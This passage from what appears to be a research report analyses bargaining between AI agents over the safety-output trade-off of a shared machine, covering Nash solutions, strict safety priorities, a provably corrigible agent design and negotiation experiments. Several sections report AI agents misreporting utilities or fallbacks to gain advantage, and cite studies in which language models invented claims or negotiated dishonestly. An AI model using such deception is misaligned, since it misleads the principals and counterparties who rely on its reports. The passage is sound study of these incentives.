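| Weight on safety (α) | Speed | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |

Each agent would want most of the weight, so someone outside the bargain has to choose α. On a single machine, this is no easier than choosing the speed, because an engineer has to know the right speed to find the right weight. For example, a speed of 0.3 requires setting α to 0.835. A weight is more useful as a policy for many machines.

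Even a heavy weight doesn't guarantee a low speed. With α at 0.9, installing the backup controller that preserves half the task agent's output during a jam raises the speed from 0.229 to 0.567 and makes the machine six times as dangerous. A principal who needs the danger to stay below some level has to set a limit.

### Putting a limit on the speed

| Highest speed allowed | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
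|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.577 | 0.618 |
| 0.6 | 0.577 | 0.468 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.414 |

A cap of 0.6, like the earlier cap of 0.7, doesn't change the Nash solution. With a cap of 0.5, the Nash product is still rising when the speed reaches the cap, so the agents settle on a speed of 0.5.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, capping speed at 0.6 also lowers the task agent's largest possible gain. The agents therefore settle on a speed of 0.468, even though the regulator only wanted to rule out speeds above 0.6.

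This gives agents a reason to assert limits. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the safety agent could declare speeds above 0.9 unacceptable. The agents would not have chosen those speeds anyway, but the declaration lowers the agreed speed from 0.618 to 0.588. The task agent could reply that output below a speed of 0.5 is worthless to its customers. If the agents accept that claim and not the safety agent's, the agreed speed rises to 0.693.

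Neither claim has any effect under the Nash solution, but a more extreme claim does. A safety agent that insists on a speed of at most 0.3 gets 0.3, and a task agent that insists on at least 0.8 gets 0.8. If both insist, no speed satisfies both and the machine jams. The resilience agent in the power-grid experiment similarly stopped conceding on its batteries, but the program imposed an average anyway.

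A safety limit should come from a law, an engineering test or a principal with authority over both agents, rather than from either bargaining agent. Outsiders may still struggle to check the limit if only one agent has information about how dangerous a machine is.

### Safety at any price

Some people describe safety as a priority that no amount of output can outweigh. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic*, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. An agent with these preferences always picks the safer option and considers output only when two options are equally safe.

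A second priority matters only when options tie on the first. On the shared machine, no two speeds are equally dangerous, so output would never count and the agent would prefer a speed of zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates the rule with an agent on a small map where some moves carry a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. From one starting point, the agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it heads for the reward.

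No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences if danger and output vary continuously and separately. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, traces the example to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. The usual proof runs as follows:

1. At any given level of danger, high output must have a higher utility than low output. Each level therefore takes up a stretch of the number line.
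2. Every option at a safer level must rank above every option at a more dangerous one, so the stretches can't overlap.
3. Each stretch contains at least one fraction, so every level of danger would have a fraction of its own.
4. A continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

Shakerinava and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering gambles. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Suppose a designer tries to express this numerically by assigning 1 to a fast run, 0.5 to a slow run and minus one million to an accident. The agent will still prefer the fast run whenever its chance of an accident is below about one in two million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but can't remove it.

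The axiom conflicts with continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast run and the accident to be exactly as good as the slow run. Under Safety First, every gamble with a chance of an accident is worse than the slow run, and the fast run with no such chance is better, so no gamble is exactly as good. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences without continuity can still be represented, but by a list of numbers that the agent compares in order. In the map example, the list is the probability of staying safe, followed by the expected reward.

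Combining weighted scores into one total can have the same effect as strict priority when violations come in discrete steps. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent adds up five weighted scores, for deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Waiting for human approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, while the task score stays between −B and B. If these were the only two scores, waiting for approval would always give the higher total as long as the weight on deference was more than B times the weight on the task.

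The method depends on the jump from 1 to −1. On the shared machine, danger starts at zero and grows smoothly, so the first small increase in speed barely reduces safety. The machine therefore keeps moving at every weight below 1. Nayebi's guarantee is also weaker when the agent learns its scores from data. In that case, it only limits the probability of a violation, and the limit loosens as the errors in the scores grow.

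### Bargaining with strict priorities

The Nash product needs a single number for each agent's gain, so it can't be computed for an agent whose preferences are represented by a list of numbers. *Two-person Bargaining with Lexicographic Preferences* (Glycopantis, 2019) avoids this problem by using a definition of the Nash solution from Rubinstein and colleagues (1992) that relies only on the agents' preferences between gambles.

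Suppose one agent objects to an agreement by proposing an alternative and threatening to break off talks, which leaves only a probability p of reaching any deal. The objection is worth making if the agent prefers the alternative with probability p to the agreement for certain. The other agent can answer it if it prefers the agreement with probability p to the alternative for certain. An agreement is a Nash solution if the other agent can answer every objection worth making. With ordinary utilities, this is the agreement that maximizes the product of the agents' utility gains over no deal.

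Glycopantis applies the definition to two people dividing a dollar. Each cares first about the other getting as little as possible, and only then about getting more. The definition selects one outcome, in which neither gets anything. So a Nash solution can exist without utility functions, but in this example it is the same as no deal.

That result comes from envy, and strict priority for safety doesn't always lead to it. Suppose the safety agent on the shared machine ranks danger first and output second. The 1992 definition still gives a speed of 0.577. The original safety agent, which ignored output, accepted that speed because a jam was more dangerous, and adding output as a tie-breaker doesn't change this.

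An agent that puts safety above everything can still agree to a dangerous deal. A principal who wants the outcome to put safety strictly first has to restrict which deals are allowed or change the fallback, which is what happens if the agents don't agree. But if the fallback is a safe stop and moving is any riskier than stopping, the agent will reject every deal that lets the machine move.

Researchers have also studied strict priorities without bargaining. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) models situations such as a busy intersection, where drivers want to make progress but put avoiding a collision first. Its method looks for a Nash equilibrium between drivers with such priorities. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) speeds up the search by using past moves to predict what other drivers will do.

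These drivers have an advantage over the agents on the shared machine because they all want to avoid a collision. They disagree about who waits. Each answer may be a separate equilibrium, in which case the drivers still need a way to choose one.

### Choices that cannot be split

Suppose the task agent and the safety agent are steering a cart towards a pillar. The task agent wants to pass on the left, which is shorter, and the safety agent wants to pass on the right, where there is more room. Both routes are safe, but a procedure that averages the agents' steering commands, like the one in the power-grid experiment, would drive the cart straight into the pillar.

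Suppose the left route is worth 1 to the task agent and 0.6 to the safety agent, the right route is worth 0.6 and 1 respectively, and a collision is worth 0 to both. Each route has a Nash product of 0.6, so the Nash solution doesn't determine which one to take. *Rationality and Solutions to Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2011) points out that the Nash solution typically gives several answers when the feasible set isn't convex.

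Xu and Yoshihara derive this many-valued version from efficiency, scale invariance, equal treatment of the agents and two conditions on consistent choice. Under one of those conditions, if two agreements tie when they are the only candidates, the solution must select both or neither in a larger problem. Adding more routes therefore can't break the tie between left and right.

A public coin flip gives each agent 0.8 on average, for a product of 0.64. Once the agents allow lotteries, this coin flip is the only Nash solution.

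Lotteries also make the result less sensitive to small changes. Suppose the shared machine vibrates dangerously at speeds between 0.5 and 0.65, so a regulator bans that range. The Nash product is 0.3750 at a speed of 0.5 and 0.3754 at 0.65, so the machine runs at 0.65. If the regulator extends the ban to 0.66, the product at 0.66 is only 0.3725, so the machine slows to 0.5. With a lottery between the two ends of the banned range, the same extension only lowers the chance of the higher speed from 51% to 46%.

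A lottery over options can meet a safety limit on average even if some of its outcomes exceed the limit. Suppose a machine has only two settings, stopped, with a danger of 0, and full speed, with a danger of 1, and the limit is 0.25. Running it at full speed a quarter of the time meets the limit on average but exceeds it whenever the machine runs. Designers who want the limit to apply every time have to remove the options that exceed it before they allow a lottery over the rest.

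### Limits that clash

When agents are setting a single speed, they can check whether several limits are compatible by comparing them in pairs. If every pair can be satisfied together, then some speed satisfies all of them. This isn't true when they are setting two speeds. Suppose two machines each have a speed limit of 0.5, and a contract requires their speeds to add up to at least 1.2. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but all three can't, so no bargaining rule can find an acceptable agreement.

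Aircraft can get into the same position. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) considers air taxis that can't stop in mid-air and can turn only slowly. A program can calculate whether any two of them can still avoid each other, then adjust their planned moves as little as possible to keep them apart.

In one example, three aircraft start in positions where each pair could avoid a collision. But the turn an aircraft makes to avoid one neighbour takes it too close to the other, and all three end up closer than the required distance. Engineers call such a position a "leaky corner". Finding every leaky corner would require analysing all the aircraft together, which quickly becomes too much to compute.

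Choi and colleagues instead train the aircraft to stay out of crowds, by penalising each one for approaching others when two or more are already within a certain range. At most one neighbour then needs urgent attention, and the two-aircraft calculation can handle it. The researchers simulated heavy air-taxi traffic around San Francisco, with eight aircraft merging into one corridor or sixteen using two corridors that cross.

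| Training | Merging: average travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: average travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Pairwise safety filter | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and crowding penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The near-collision rate is the share of recorded moments in which two aircraft were closer than the required distance. At the crossing, training with the pairwise filter alone more than doubled this rate. Adding the crowding penalty brought it back to about the level without safety measures, and travel time was a third shorter. The aircraft gained most by avoiding situations where limits conflicted. However, the method guarantees safety only for pairs of aircraft, and the remaining near-collisions show that this isn't enough.

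Agents can also share a single safety limit, so someone has to decide which of them should give way. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) studies three robots that push a package past obstacles. When the package hits something, it isn't obvious which robot was at fault. If all three receive the same penalty in training, they can learn corrections that cancel out, leaving the package stuck.

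The method calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the package's clearance and divides the penalty in proportion. The table shows how often the package reached its goal without touching an obstacle.

| Obstacles | Penalty divided by influence | Best other method with a penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

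With one obstacle, the existing method did no better than ignoring the limit. With three obstacles, every method nearly always failed, and the difference between the top two was within the variation between training runs.

The method did better in a traffic simulation in which six districts sent cars through a shared centre with limited capacity. It almost eliminated overloading, and drivers completed 71.4% as many trips as they did without the limit. Two other methods prevented overloading about as well, but drivers completed only 47.6% and 42.5% as many trips.

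These robots and districts all pursue the same reward, so none objects to its share of the penalty. Agents with different principals would have a reason to object to a large share, because the agent with the largest share has to change its behaviour most. They might have to bargain over the division of responsibility before using such a method.

### Settling requirements by argument

When two limits clash, a number between them may satisfy neither. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the design of a self-driving car. A safety agent requests 500 milliseconds to combine and double-check the car's sensor data. An efficiency agent requests a result within 30 milliseconds, because the car updates its plan that often. A compromise of 100 milliseconds would be too slow for the planner and would still cut the safety check to a fifth of the requested time.

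ArgRE is a system in which language-model agents negotiate such requirements by arguing. Each agent represents one concern, such as safety, efficiency or privacy. An agent proposes a requirement, another criticises it, and the first can revise it. The system records each of these steps as an argument. A criticism attacks the proposal it objects to, and a revision attacks both the original proposal and the criticism it answers. A conventional program then accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It also accepts an argument if accepted arguments attack all of its attackers.

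In the example, the agents agreed on two checks. A fast check finishes within 30 milliseconds and handles at least 99% of cases. A thorough check handles unusual cases, takes up to 500 milliseconds, and runs separately so the planner doesn't have to wait for it. A backup keeps the car's planning going while the thorough check runs. This is better than any single time limit because it gives both agents most of what they wanted.

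The language models came up with this idea while negotiating, and the formal rules only determined what was accepted. The original 500-millisecond proposal was also accepted under those rules, because both arguments against it had been defeated. A later step merged that proposal with the final version.

Cheng and colleagues tested what the formal rules add by comparing ArgRE with a version that merges requirements using priority weights. Three people rated how well each system justified its decisions, giving ArgRE an average of 4.32 out of 5 and the other version 3.07. This result is unsurprising because the raters saw the map of arguments for ArgRE but only a list of requirements for the other version. They also often disagreed with each other.

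ArgRE's requirements covered 84.7% of the relevant clauses in industry standards, while the simpler version covered 98.2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to discarded drafts. When a replacement draft left out the part that satisfied a clause, that clause was no longer covered. This is a serious weakness for a safety engineer, because a requirement can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it.

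Priority weights can also decide the outcome when two arguments attack each other. In the car example, the efficiency agent's fast check conflicted with another agent's limit on electrical power. Under the cautious version of the rules, the system rejects both arguments and asks a person to decide. Under the more permissive version, it keeps the one with the higher priority weight, which someone has to set in advance.

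### Bargaining over the limit itself

Stakeholders could instead negotiate the limit and leave daily decisions to the agents. *Bargaining Over Bias* tests this for fairness requirements in AI systems. Simulated stakeholders bargain over how much disparity a system may show, how much weight to give harm, and how much accuracy to give up.

In simulations with 20 stakeholders, requiring unanimity never produced an agreement. The most successful procedure used the stakeholders' median position to narrow the options and then applied Nash bargaining. It reached agreement in all 150 rounds and scored 4.06 for total satisfaction, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. The score covers only the stakeholders, so it doesn't measure whether the resulting limits would protect anyone else.

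A median is useful because one stakeholder among 20 can barely move it by making an extreme demand. With two agents, the median is the midpoint between their demands, so either can shift it by exaggerating.

The task agent and the safety agent would also gain little from bargaining over a speed limit before bargaining over the speed itself. Under the Nash solution, any limit above 0.577 has no effect and any lower limit becomes the agreed speed, so they would be bargaining over the same thing twice. Separate talks about the limit make more sense when they include others, such as the workers near the machine.

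### Whether to trade safety at the margin

Refusing every trade of safety for output would make most useful activity impossible. Raising the machine's speed from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to output and only 0.01 to danger. A principal who refuses all such trades can't run the machine, and a hospital that did the same could never send a donor organ by drone.

People who say safety comes first usually mean that it comes first within limits. Glycopantis gives the example of airline passengers who won't accept more risk to arrive sooner, as long as the plane arrives within a certain time. They have already accepted some risk by flying, and might feel differently if the safest flight took a week.

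Insisting on one safety measure can also create other dangers. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres in the 500 milliseconds that the safety agent requested for its check. If the car has to wait for the result, a more thorough check can make it less safe.

The main argument against trading off safety is that bargaining can set a rate for trading danger against output that nobody has considered. At the Nash speed, that rate depends on the agents' utilities and on the jam that results if they fail to agree, and nobody has asked the people near the machine whether the extra output is worth the risk. A backup controller, a threat or a more patient task agent could change the rate, even though injuries would be just as serious.

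Small trades also add up. If the agents renegotiate every month and raise the speed by 0.02 each time, it rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in 15 months. No single step adds more than 0.024 to the danger, but over the 15 months the danger quadruples. A fixed limit prevents this drift. It is also easier to enforce than a trade-off, because an inspector can measure the machine's speed without knowing either agent's utility function.

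For the shared machine, a sensible arrangement is for someone outside the bargain to set a limit, a controller to enforce it and the agents to bargain within it. The Nash solution suits this arrangement because an agent can't improve its deal by asserting limits that don't exclude the agreed speed. When a limit does exclude that speed, the machine runs at the limit, so whoever sets it should leave a margin for faulty sensors. That person still has to trade safety for output, since raising the limit from 0.40 to 0.45 allows 0.05 more output but adds about 0.04 to the danger.

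## Private information and different estimates of the danger

Anyone who sets a speed limit or calculates a bargain for the shared machine has to know how dangerous each speed is. If only the safety agent has that information, it can choose what to report.

The Nash solution depends on how an agent's utilities change with speed, but not on their scale. Suppose the safety agent reports a utility of 1 − x instead of its true 1 − x², as if danger grew in proportion to speed. The program then maximises x(1 − x), and the speed falls from 0.577 to 0.5. The task agent can respond by reporting x² instead of x, as if half speed produced only a quarter of the value of full speed.

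| Who lies | Speed | Task agent's true utility | Safety agent's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Safety agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Task agent | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.556 |

Each agent does better by lying, whatever the other does. When both lie, the task agent does better than if both had reported honestly, and the safety agent does worse.

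The table assumes that the program considers only fixed speeds. If it also considers lotteries and both agents lie, the best deal according to their reports is a coin flip between stopping and full speed. The coin flip is really worth only 0.5 to each agent, so both do worse than if they had been honest. Lotteries also discourage bigger lies. If the safety agent reports (1 − x)³ and the task agent is honest, a program limited to fixed speeds chooses 0.25, but one that allows lotteries chooses the coin flip, which leaves the safety agent with 0.5 instead of 0.667.

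An agent can also lie about its fallback. A task agent that falsely claims to have the backup controller raises the Nash speed to 0.768. *LLM Rationalis?* found that some language models invented claims about their alternatives to a deal, and that OpenAI's o4-mini did so the most.

Agents can gain by lying even when they have very little to report. In *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020), agents only mark each item as liked or not liked, yet one of them raises its utility under the Nash solution from 0.50 to 0.55 by submitting a false list. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) proves that an agent can benefit from an obvious lie under any procedure that always maximises the Nash product. In the proof, the worst outcome from lying is better than the worst outcome from honesty, so the agent can see the advantage of lying without knowing what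 the others want.

Other rules also reward misreporting. According to *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016), an agent can gain under an egalitarian division of goods by understating the value of what it receives and overstating the value of what it gives up. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) proves that when requests are averaged and agents don't randomise, all but at most one of them exaggerate as far as they can in equilibrium. Suppose two agents' favourite speeds are 0.6 and 0.8, and a controller averages their requests. The second agent requests the maximum, 1, and the first requests 0.2, which brings the average to exactly 0.6.

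A principal can also lie to its own agent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies users who choose which utilities to give their learning agents. In two-player games with two actions each and opposing interests, a user can often gain by giving false utilities, but if both users do so, they get the same result as if both had been honest. Checking such an agent for dishonesty would not reveal the lie, because the agent is pursuing the utilities it was given.

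### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A better procedure might seem able to remove the reward for lying. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this has a cost even in a simple sale. One seller has a single indivisible object, and one buyer may want it. The theorem assumes that:

- each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only a range and a probability distribution for the other side's value;
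- the two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap;
- both sides are risk-neutral and care about money in the same way at every price.

Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or one side sometimes has to take part even though it expects to lose by doing so.

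The theorem covers every possible procedure, including open-ended conversation. For any negotiation in which both sides follow their best strategies, one could build a program that asks for their true values and then plays those strategies for them. If an agent could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained by negotiating differently, so it would not have been following its best strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to study procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium.

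Suppose one agent is selling an hour of computing time to another. The seller's cost and the buyer's value can each be anything from $0 to $1, with every amount equally likely. One way to give both agents a reason to report honestly is to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither side's report then affects its own price. But someone has to cover the difference, which averages about 17 cents per negotiation, the same as the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

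Without a subsidy, the best procedure is for both sides to name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25 cents, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus about 8 cents. If the cost is 50 cents and the value is 70 cents, the seller asks for 58 cents and the buyer offers 55 cents, so they miss a deal that would have gained the two sides 20 cents in total. They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25 cents. They complete 56% of the worthwhile trades but get 84% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss have small gains.

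Even more intelligent agents can't avoid this loss as long as they keep their information private and pursue their own interests. Qian and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason not to expect players to reach the maximum in their chip-trading game.

The theorem's conditions matter. If the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. Efficient trade can also be possible when each side starts out owning half the object. According to the textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the result can also fail when the parties trade a continuous quantity. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to the shared machine, which has a dial, but the agents there still have a reason to lie under the Nash solution.

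### Language models with secrets

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five language models and found that when only one side knew the other's exact limit, the side that didn't know got 58% to 70% of the gain from a deal. In theory, the side that knows should get most of it. A buyer and a seller negotiated over goods such as a kilogram of rice, which was worth $1.20 to $2.10 to the seller and $2.10 to $3.00 to the buyer. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price.

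The uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials. The informed agents made more moderate opening demands and conceded more. They also misled the other side but gained nothing from it. Another language model, acting as judge, scored their honesty at only 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. A second judge ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but disagreed about some of the scores.

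Training can make dishonesty more profitable. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, only to maximise its own profit as a buyer, the price moved in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell. Under one training method, sellers on average charged buyers more than the goods were worth to the buyers. Training both sides together led to fewer deals and lowered the total gain by up to 14 percentage points. The researchers didn't test larger models this way, but a company that rewards a negotiating agent only for profit should expect this risk.

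An agent can also exploit private information without lying. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The effective strategies used a series of offers to get different prices from different opponents. For example, a seller can start with a high price and lower it slowly, so that the buyers who want the item most pay more.

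### What verification can change

Audits can remove the incentive to lie. On the shared machine, the safety agent gets 0.75 by lying to an honest task agent and 0.667 by telling the truth. If an agent caught lying loses the deal, audits have to catch more than about 11% of the safety agent's lies to deter them, and more than 18% of the task agent's.

If agents can prove what they know, they may disclose it without an audit. Suppose an inspector has graded the machine's danger from 1 to 5, and only the safety agent has the certificate. The safety agent wants the machine to look dangerous, so it would show a 5. The task agent therefore assumes that a hidden certificate has a grade of 4 or less, which gives the safety agent a reason to show a 4. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and a 2, so the task agent can infer that a hidden certificate has a grade of 1. *Covert learning and disclosure*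 (2023) notes that this reasoning fails when agents can prove only part of what they know. For instance, a safety agent might be able to prove that a test went badly, but not that it ran no other tests.

Some principals withhold information because the other side could misuse it. If an inventor describes an invention to a buyer, for example, the buyer may use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that both sides send AI agents into a secure computing environment, where the agents can inspect the invention but only the agreed result can leave. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents make a deal. *Conditional Recall* (2025) extends the idea to valuations, which agents could share while bargaining if the hardware guaranteed their deletion afterwards.

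Secure hardware can prove which program ran and keep its inputs secret, but it can't verify that a principal entered its true valuation. The message checks that Albayaydh and Zhao tested can't verify this either.

Even accurate disclosure can backfire. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared ten recent models in three kinds of market. Agents given partial information learned facts such as how the other side ranked the goods or whether any profitable price existed, while those given full information learned everyone's exact values.

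| Market and model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Trading goods, GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trading goods, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers, Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

The percentages are shares of the largest possible total gain. In the auctions, full information led agents to demand better prices, so some buyers offered less than sellers asked even though both would have gained from a trade. In the trading game, full information helped Claude Sonnet 5 find better trades.

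These agents all acted for themselves. A company that verifies both agents' values could instead give those values to a program that calculates the deal, and tell the agents only the result. On the shared machine, this would give the speed of 0.577 without letting either agent use the other's numbers against it.

### When caution is costly

The safety agent's and the task agent's false reports about the shared machine both work by making the agent look more willing to gamble than it is. The safety agent actually prefers any speed below 0.707 to a coin flip between stopping and full speed, but when it reports 1 − x, it appears to prefer only speeds below 0.5.

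An agent benefits from hiding its caution because the Nash solution gives a cautious agent less. In the earlier example, where a risk-neutral agent and one with square-root utility divide a pie, the cautious agent gets only a third, the share t that maximises √t · (1 − t).

At an even split, each agent might consider holding out for 60%. To get it, the risk-neutral agent would accept up to a 17% chance of ending up with nothing, but the cautious agent would accept only about 9%, so it is easier to pressure into conceding. When the cautious agent's share falls to a third, both agents are willing to take the same risk for a small improvement.

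Making the safety agent more risk-averse can make the machine more dangerous. If the agent's utility is √(1 − x²) instead of 1 − x², it ranks all speeds in the same order but is less willing to gamble. The Nash speed rises from 0.577 to 0.707, and the danger rises from 0.333 to 0.5. An agent trained to avoid risk in general may therefore be a poor negotiator for safety, because it is also less willing to risk a breakdown in talks.

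A principal could make its safety agent bolder in negotiations, but this is another way of giving an agent false utilities. If the other side does the same, the talks are more likely to fail. If the risk of a breakdown is real, the principal also has to live with any deadlock that results.

### Weights that depend on predictions

Two principals can disagree about danger even when neither is hiding information. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied two principals who share one agent but have different beliefs about the world. They looked for policies that are Pareto-efficient when each principal judges them by its own beliefs.

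In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

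A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If her weight is higher, it always gives her the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob always gets the whole cake. Harsanyi's defence of fixed weights therefore works only when the principals have the same beliefs.

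Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy must evaluate each principal's utility using that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's initial weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed, so weight shifts towards whoever predicted better.

The proof uses an imaginary coin flip, with the initial weights as the odds, to decide both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. A policy is efficient if it is the best policy for this imaginary world. As evidence comes in, the agent updates its estimate of how the coin landed, as it would any other probability.

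Suppose a cautious principal expects an accident on 10% of trips and a confident one expects an accident on 1%. They start with equal weights. After 20 trips without an accident, the cautious principal's weight is

0.9²⁰ / (0.9²⁰ + 0.99²⁰) = 0.13

If the next trip ends in an accident, the cautious principal's side of the fraction is multiplied by 0.10 and the confident principal's by 0.01. The cautious principal's weight rises from 0.13 to 0.60, and it takes another 24 trips without an accident to bring it back down to 0.13.

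These weights could greatly affect the shared machine's speed. Suppose the cautious principal owns the safety agent, the confident one owns the task agent, and the machine runs at the speed that maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities. Other vehicles make the trips, so the machine's speed doesn't affect the evidence. The machine starts at half speed. It reaches full speed after eight quiet trips and stays there until the accident, when it slows to 0.34 of full speed.

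### Rare disasters

Eight trips without an accident are weak evidence that accidents are rare. Even if the cautious principal's estimate is exactly right, there is a 43% chance of no accident in eight trips and a 12% chance of none in 20. The cautious principal can therefore lose most of its influence through ordinary luck.

For rarer accidents, the weights move more slowly but the same problem remains. Suppose one principal expects an accident on one trip in 1,000 and the other on one in 10,000. After 1,000 trips without an accident, the cautious principal's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.29. Even if its estimate is right, there is a 37% chance of a run like this. An accident on the next trip would raise its weight to 0.80, but only after the harm it wanted to prevent, and if the accident destroys the machine, there are no decisions left to influence.

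A principal who understands this could ask for a larger initial weight, or for a speed limit that doesn't depend on anyone's record of predictions. The principals could also forecast near misses, which are more common than accidents and would show sooner who estimates the danger more accurately.

The theorem can seem unfair because a principal who makes poor predictions loses influence over the agent's goals as well as its forecasts, and people still deserve protection if they overestimated a risk. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) explains the shift as settling a bet. Both principals prefer this arrangement at the start because each expects to predict better than the other. Their initial preference is a good reason to hold two companies to a contract they signed, but a much weaker reason to apply the rule to people who never agreed to it.

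The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch notes that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't. Alice would then want to learn from Bob and might give up some weight in exchange for his information. Principals may also misreport their beliefs to make the agent's decisions seem more important to them. The principal who is losing the bet may want to leave the agreement, so someone has to enforce it.

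### The cost of reaching agreement

Instead of betting, principals could exchange information until their estimates match. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this can take. In the paper's model, N agents, which can include people, have to agree on M objectives. They agree on an objective when their estimates of its expected value are very likely to differ by at most a small margin, ε.

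Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method requires at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. More computing power doesn't lower it, because it is a minimum on how much the agents have to tell each other.

For ten agents, 50 objectives and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives a minimum of only about 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, ignoring a constant factor. A stronger result applies to methods in which the agents first work out a shared starting belief and each bit changes their beliefs only by a limited amount. It replaces log(1/ε) in the formula with Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. Thirty yes-or-no facts produce about a billion possible situations, so with ν at 0.1, the same ten agents would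 need about 67 gigabytes.

Agents with limited computing power also have difficulty with rare events. Nayebi analyses a method in which agents estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-million outcome, they may need on the order of a million samples before they can start to discuss it. Checking every situation equally would waste most of those samples on harmless situations.

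Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating checks on the situations that matter most for safety. For the shared machine, the principals could test mostly at high speeds, where a small increase adds the most danger. They could also make a deal while they still disagree, as Alice and Bob do with the cake. If both would accept a speed of 0.3, they don't have to settle whether the accident rate is 10% or 1%.

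## Deals among three or more agents, and the people left out

When two agents bargain, either can block a deal, which leaves both with the fallback. With three agents, two can make a deal without the third, so what an agent can demand depends on what each possible group could earn, as well as on what happens if nobody agrees.

A deal can also affect an agent that takes no part in it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that in Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game, every trade between two players changes which trades the third can make later.

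Most research on language models in games covers only two players. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 2,400 trials in which agents formed groups, and notes that earlier work had largely ignored coalition formation. The much older mathematical theory of coalitions assigns each possible group a value, the total its members could earn without outside help, and usually assumes that they can divide this total however they like.

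### Divisions that no group would leave

The *core* is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. For every group, the members' shares must add up to at least what the group could earn on its own.

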